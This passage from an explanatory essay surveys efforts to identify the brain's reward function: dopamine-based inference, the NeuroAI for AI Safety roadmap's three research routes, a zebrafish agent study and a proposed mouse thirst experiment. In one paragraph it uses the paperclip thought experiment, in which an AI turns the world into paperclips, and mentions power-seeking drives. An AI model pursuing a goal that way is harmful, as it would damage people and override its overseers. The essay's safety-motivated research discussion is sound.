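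They also report that the inferred rewards had a similar spread to the dopamine signals. That part of the match is less surprising because they had chosen a skewed curve for the rewards, based on earlier work that suggested dopamine signals are skewed. They call those signals left-skewed when they justify this choice, but say in the results that they are often right-skewed.

### The roadmap's routes to the reward function

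Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, want to find the brain's reward function partly so that engineers can build selected parts of it into AI systems. They would keep the drives behind cooperation and careful exploration and leave out those behind aggression and power-seeking. They illustrate the benefit of homeostatic drives with a thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them. With homeostatic drives, the AI would get less and less reward from each additional paperclip. This would weaken one motive for doing harm, though an agent could still do a lot of damage to defend its setpoint.

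They propose three routes. The first is to trace the circuits and genes that produce reward. Detailed wiring maps of flies and mice could identify which cortical areas send signals to dopamine regions, and large genetic studies could link differences in what animals like to differences in their genomes. The second is to infer reward from prediction errors, as in the formula above. The third is inverse reinforcement learning, preferably with brain recordings to limit which rewards it can infer. Most studies, including that of Wu and colleagues, have instead inferred reward from behaviour and compared it with brain recordings afterwards.

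Since the roadmap appeared, circuit tracing has produced the most specific results, including the route from sugar in the gut to the amygdala and the neurons that track isolation in mice. Cell atlases indicate where innate circuits might be, but not what they reward. Inverse reinforcement learning now works on less constrained behaviour and on rewards that change over time, which addresses the roadmap's criticism that it handled only small problems, but different reward functions can still explain the same behaviour.

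Researchers can also guess a reward function, train an artificial agent with it and compare the agent with an animal. *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) did this for larval zebrafish, which stop swimming when their efforts no longer seem to move them. The agent's reward depended on how much its current model of the world differed from a stored model of normal conditions, relative to how much it had differed recently. The agent switched between swimming and resting much as the fish do, and its internal activity accounted for nearly all the explainable variation in the activity of the fish's brain cells. Agents trained with each of several standard curiosity rewards switched less reliably.

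That counts against those alternatives, but a good match with the brain doesn't identify the reward function. Mineault and colleagues cite a study in which a network trained to predict the next word predicted people's brain activity as well as one trained to translate German into English. Earlier experiments in the zebrafish had also traced a circuit in which astrocytes, a type of support cell, add up failed swims and then suppress swimming. The fish might therefore stop by reflex, without any reward.

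For water, the second route looks feasible now. Experimenters could give a mouse equal portions of water at unpredictable times as it goes from thirsty to sated, with long enough gaps for each portion to reach the blood. Because the mouse couldn't predict each portion, its dopamine response should roughly follow the reward. For the first four drinks in the earlier homeostatic example, the squared drive formula gives rewards in the ratio 7:5:3:1, while multiplying each drink by the need gives 4:3:2:1. Dopamine may not rise in exact proportion to reward, so these ratios could be hard to tell apart. The fifth drink would be a clearer test, because the squared formula makes it a punishment while the simpler rule gives it a reward of zero.
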